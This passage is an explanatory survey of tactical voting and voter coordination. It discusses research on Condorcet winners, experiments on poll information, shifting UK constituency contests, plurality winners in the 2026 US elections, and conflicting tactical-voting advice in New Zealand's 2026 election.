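Neither figure shows whether the people who switched all chose the same candidate. *Majority Lost* (Capozza, Durante and George, 2026) instead examines election outcomes, combining constituency results from 96 countries with measures of party ideology to estimate whom voters would have preferred in each head-to-head contest. In 20% to 30% of multiparty elections since 1940, the Condorcet winner, who would beat every rival head to head, did not win. In roughly 10%, the Condorcet loser, who would lose to every rival head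 to head, won. Both outcomes were most common under plurality and where there were many parties or support shifted quickly between them.

These estimates rely on ideology to infer voters' second preferences, and ideology is a rough guide for any single constituency. They also come from elections where voters had far less information about one another than Forsythe and colleagues gave the voters in their experiments.

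Capozza and colleagues then tested the effect of better information. In four experiments around Indian elections, with more than 4,000 participants, they gave people polls for their own constituency. People updated their beliefs modestly, but their voting intentions moved by at most 2 percentage points. Undecided voters, however, became 7 percentage points more likely to support a party with a chance of winning.

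Laboratory results were very different, since polls there usually determined which candidate the majority backed. One explanation is that laboratory voters had no attachment to candidates identified only by a colour or a letter, and earned money only from the result. Capozza and colleagues favour this kind of account, in which voters care about expressing support for their party. Another explanation is that an experiment that informs only some voters doesn't create the shared knowledge that drives coordination in Myatt's model, because a voter who sees a private poll doesn't know whether others have seen it.

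### Rival challengers in recent elections

Tactical voters often use the previous election result to judge who is best placed to beat the candidate they dislike. In the United Kingdom, that result has become a much less reliable guide. Survation's *Who's in Second Place?* (2026) estimated the result in each constituency from an online poll of 8,124 adults, taken between 20 August and 4 September. Labour and the Conservatives were the top two parties in 82% of seats at the 2017 general election, almost half in 2024, and an estimated 10% in September 2026. By then, the most common contest was estimated to be between Labour and Reform UK.

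These are estimates from a model, not election results. But if they are roughly right, many voters will have to work out again which party is the main challenger in their seat, and people who want the same outcome may reach different conclusions.

In the United States, most states elect members of Congress by plurality. In *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms*, Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson (2026) report that two senators, 17 members of the House and the governor of Tennessee won in November without a majority of the votes. Party primaries, which often have more candidates, produced more such winners. In *Fewest votes wins*, Huang and Otis (2026) count 125 in that year's congressional and statewide races, the most since their organisation, FairVote, began keeping track. FairVote campaigns for ranked ballots.

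A win without a majority doesn't prove that the other voters failed to coordinate. With a result of 48%, 47% and 5%, the winner would also have won a two-way race if most of the third candidate's supporters preferred the winner to the runner-up. Vanderklipp (2026), in *Three Ways to Treat Montana's Vote Splitting Problem*, regards the state's four-candidate Senate race as vote splitting, but plurality ballots don't record the second choices that would confirm it.

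New Zealand's election in November 2026 showed that a public appeal to vote tactically may not coordinate anyone if there are several appeals. *Tactical voting adds to polling uncertainity* (Farrar, 2026), a blog post from the last days of the campaign, lists the conflicting advice. One former leader of the National Party told the party's supporters that they would help it most by voting for someone else, while another told them to give National both of their votes. Some campaigners urged left-wing voters to support the Opportunity party so that it would reach 5% of the vote, the threshold for a share of the seats. Others warned that Opportunity might then support National.

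The 5% threshold creates the problem that Slinko and White call undershooting. If enough left-wing voters move to Opportunity, the party enters parliament, but if too few do, their votes elect nobody and their previous parties are weaker.
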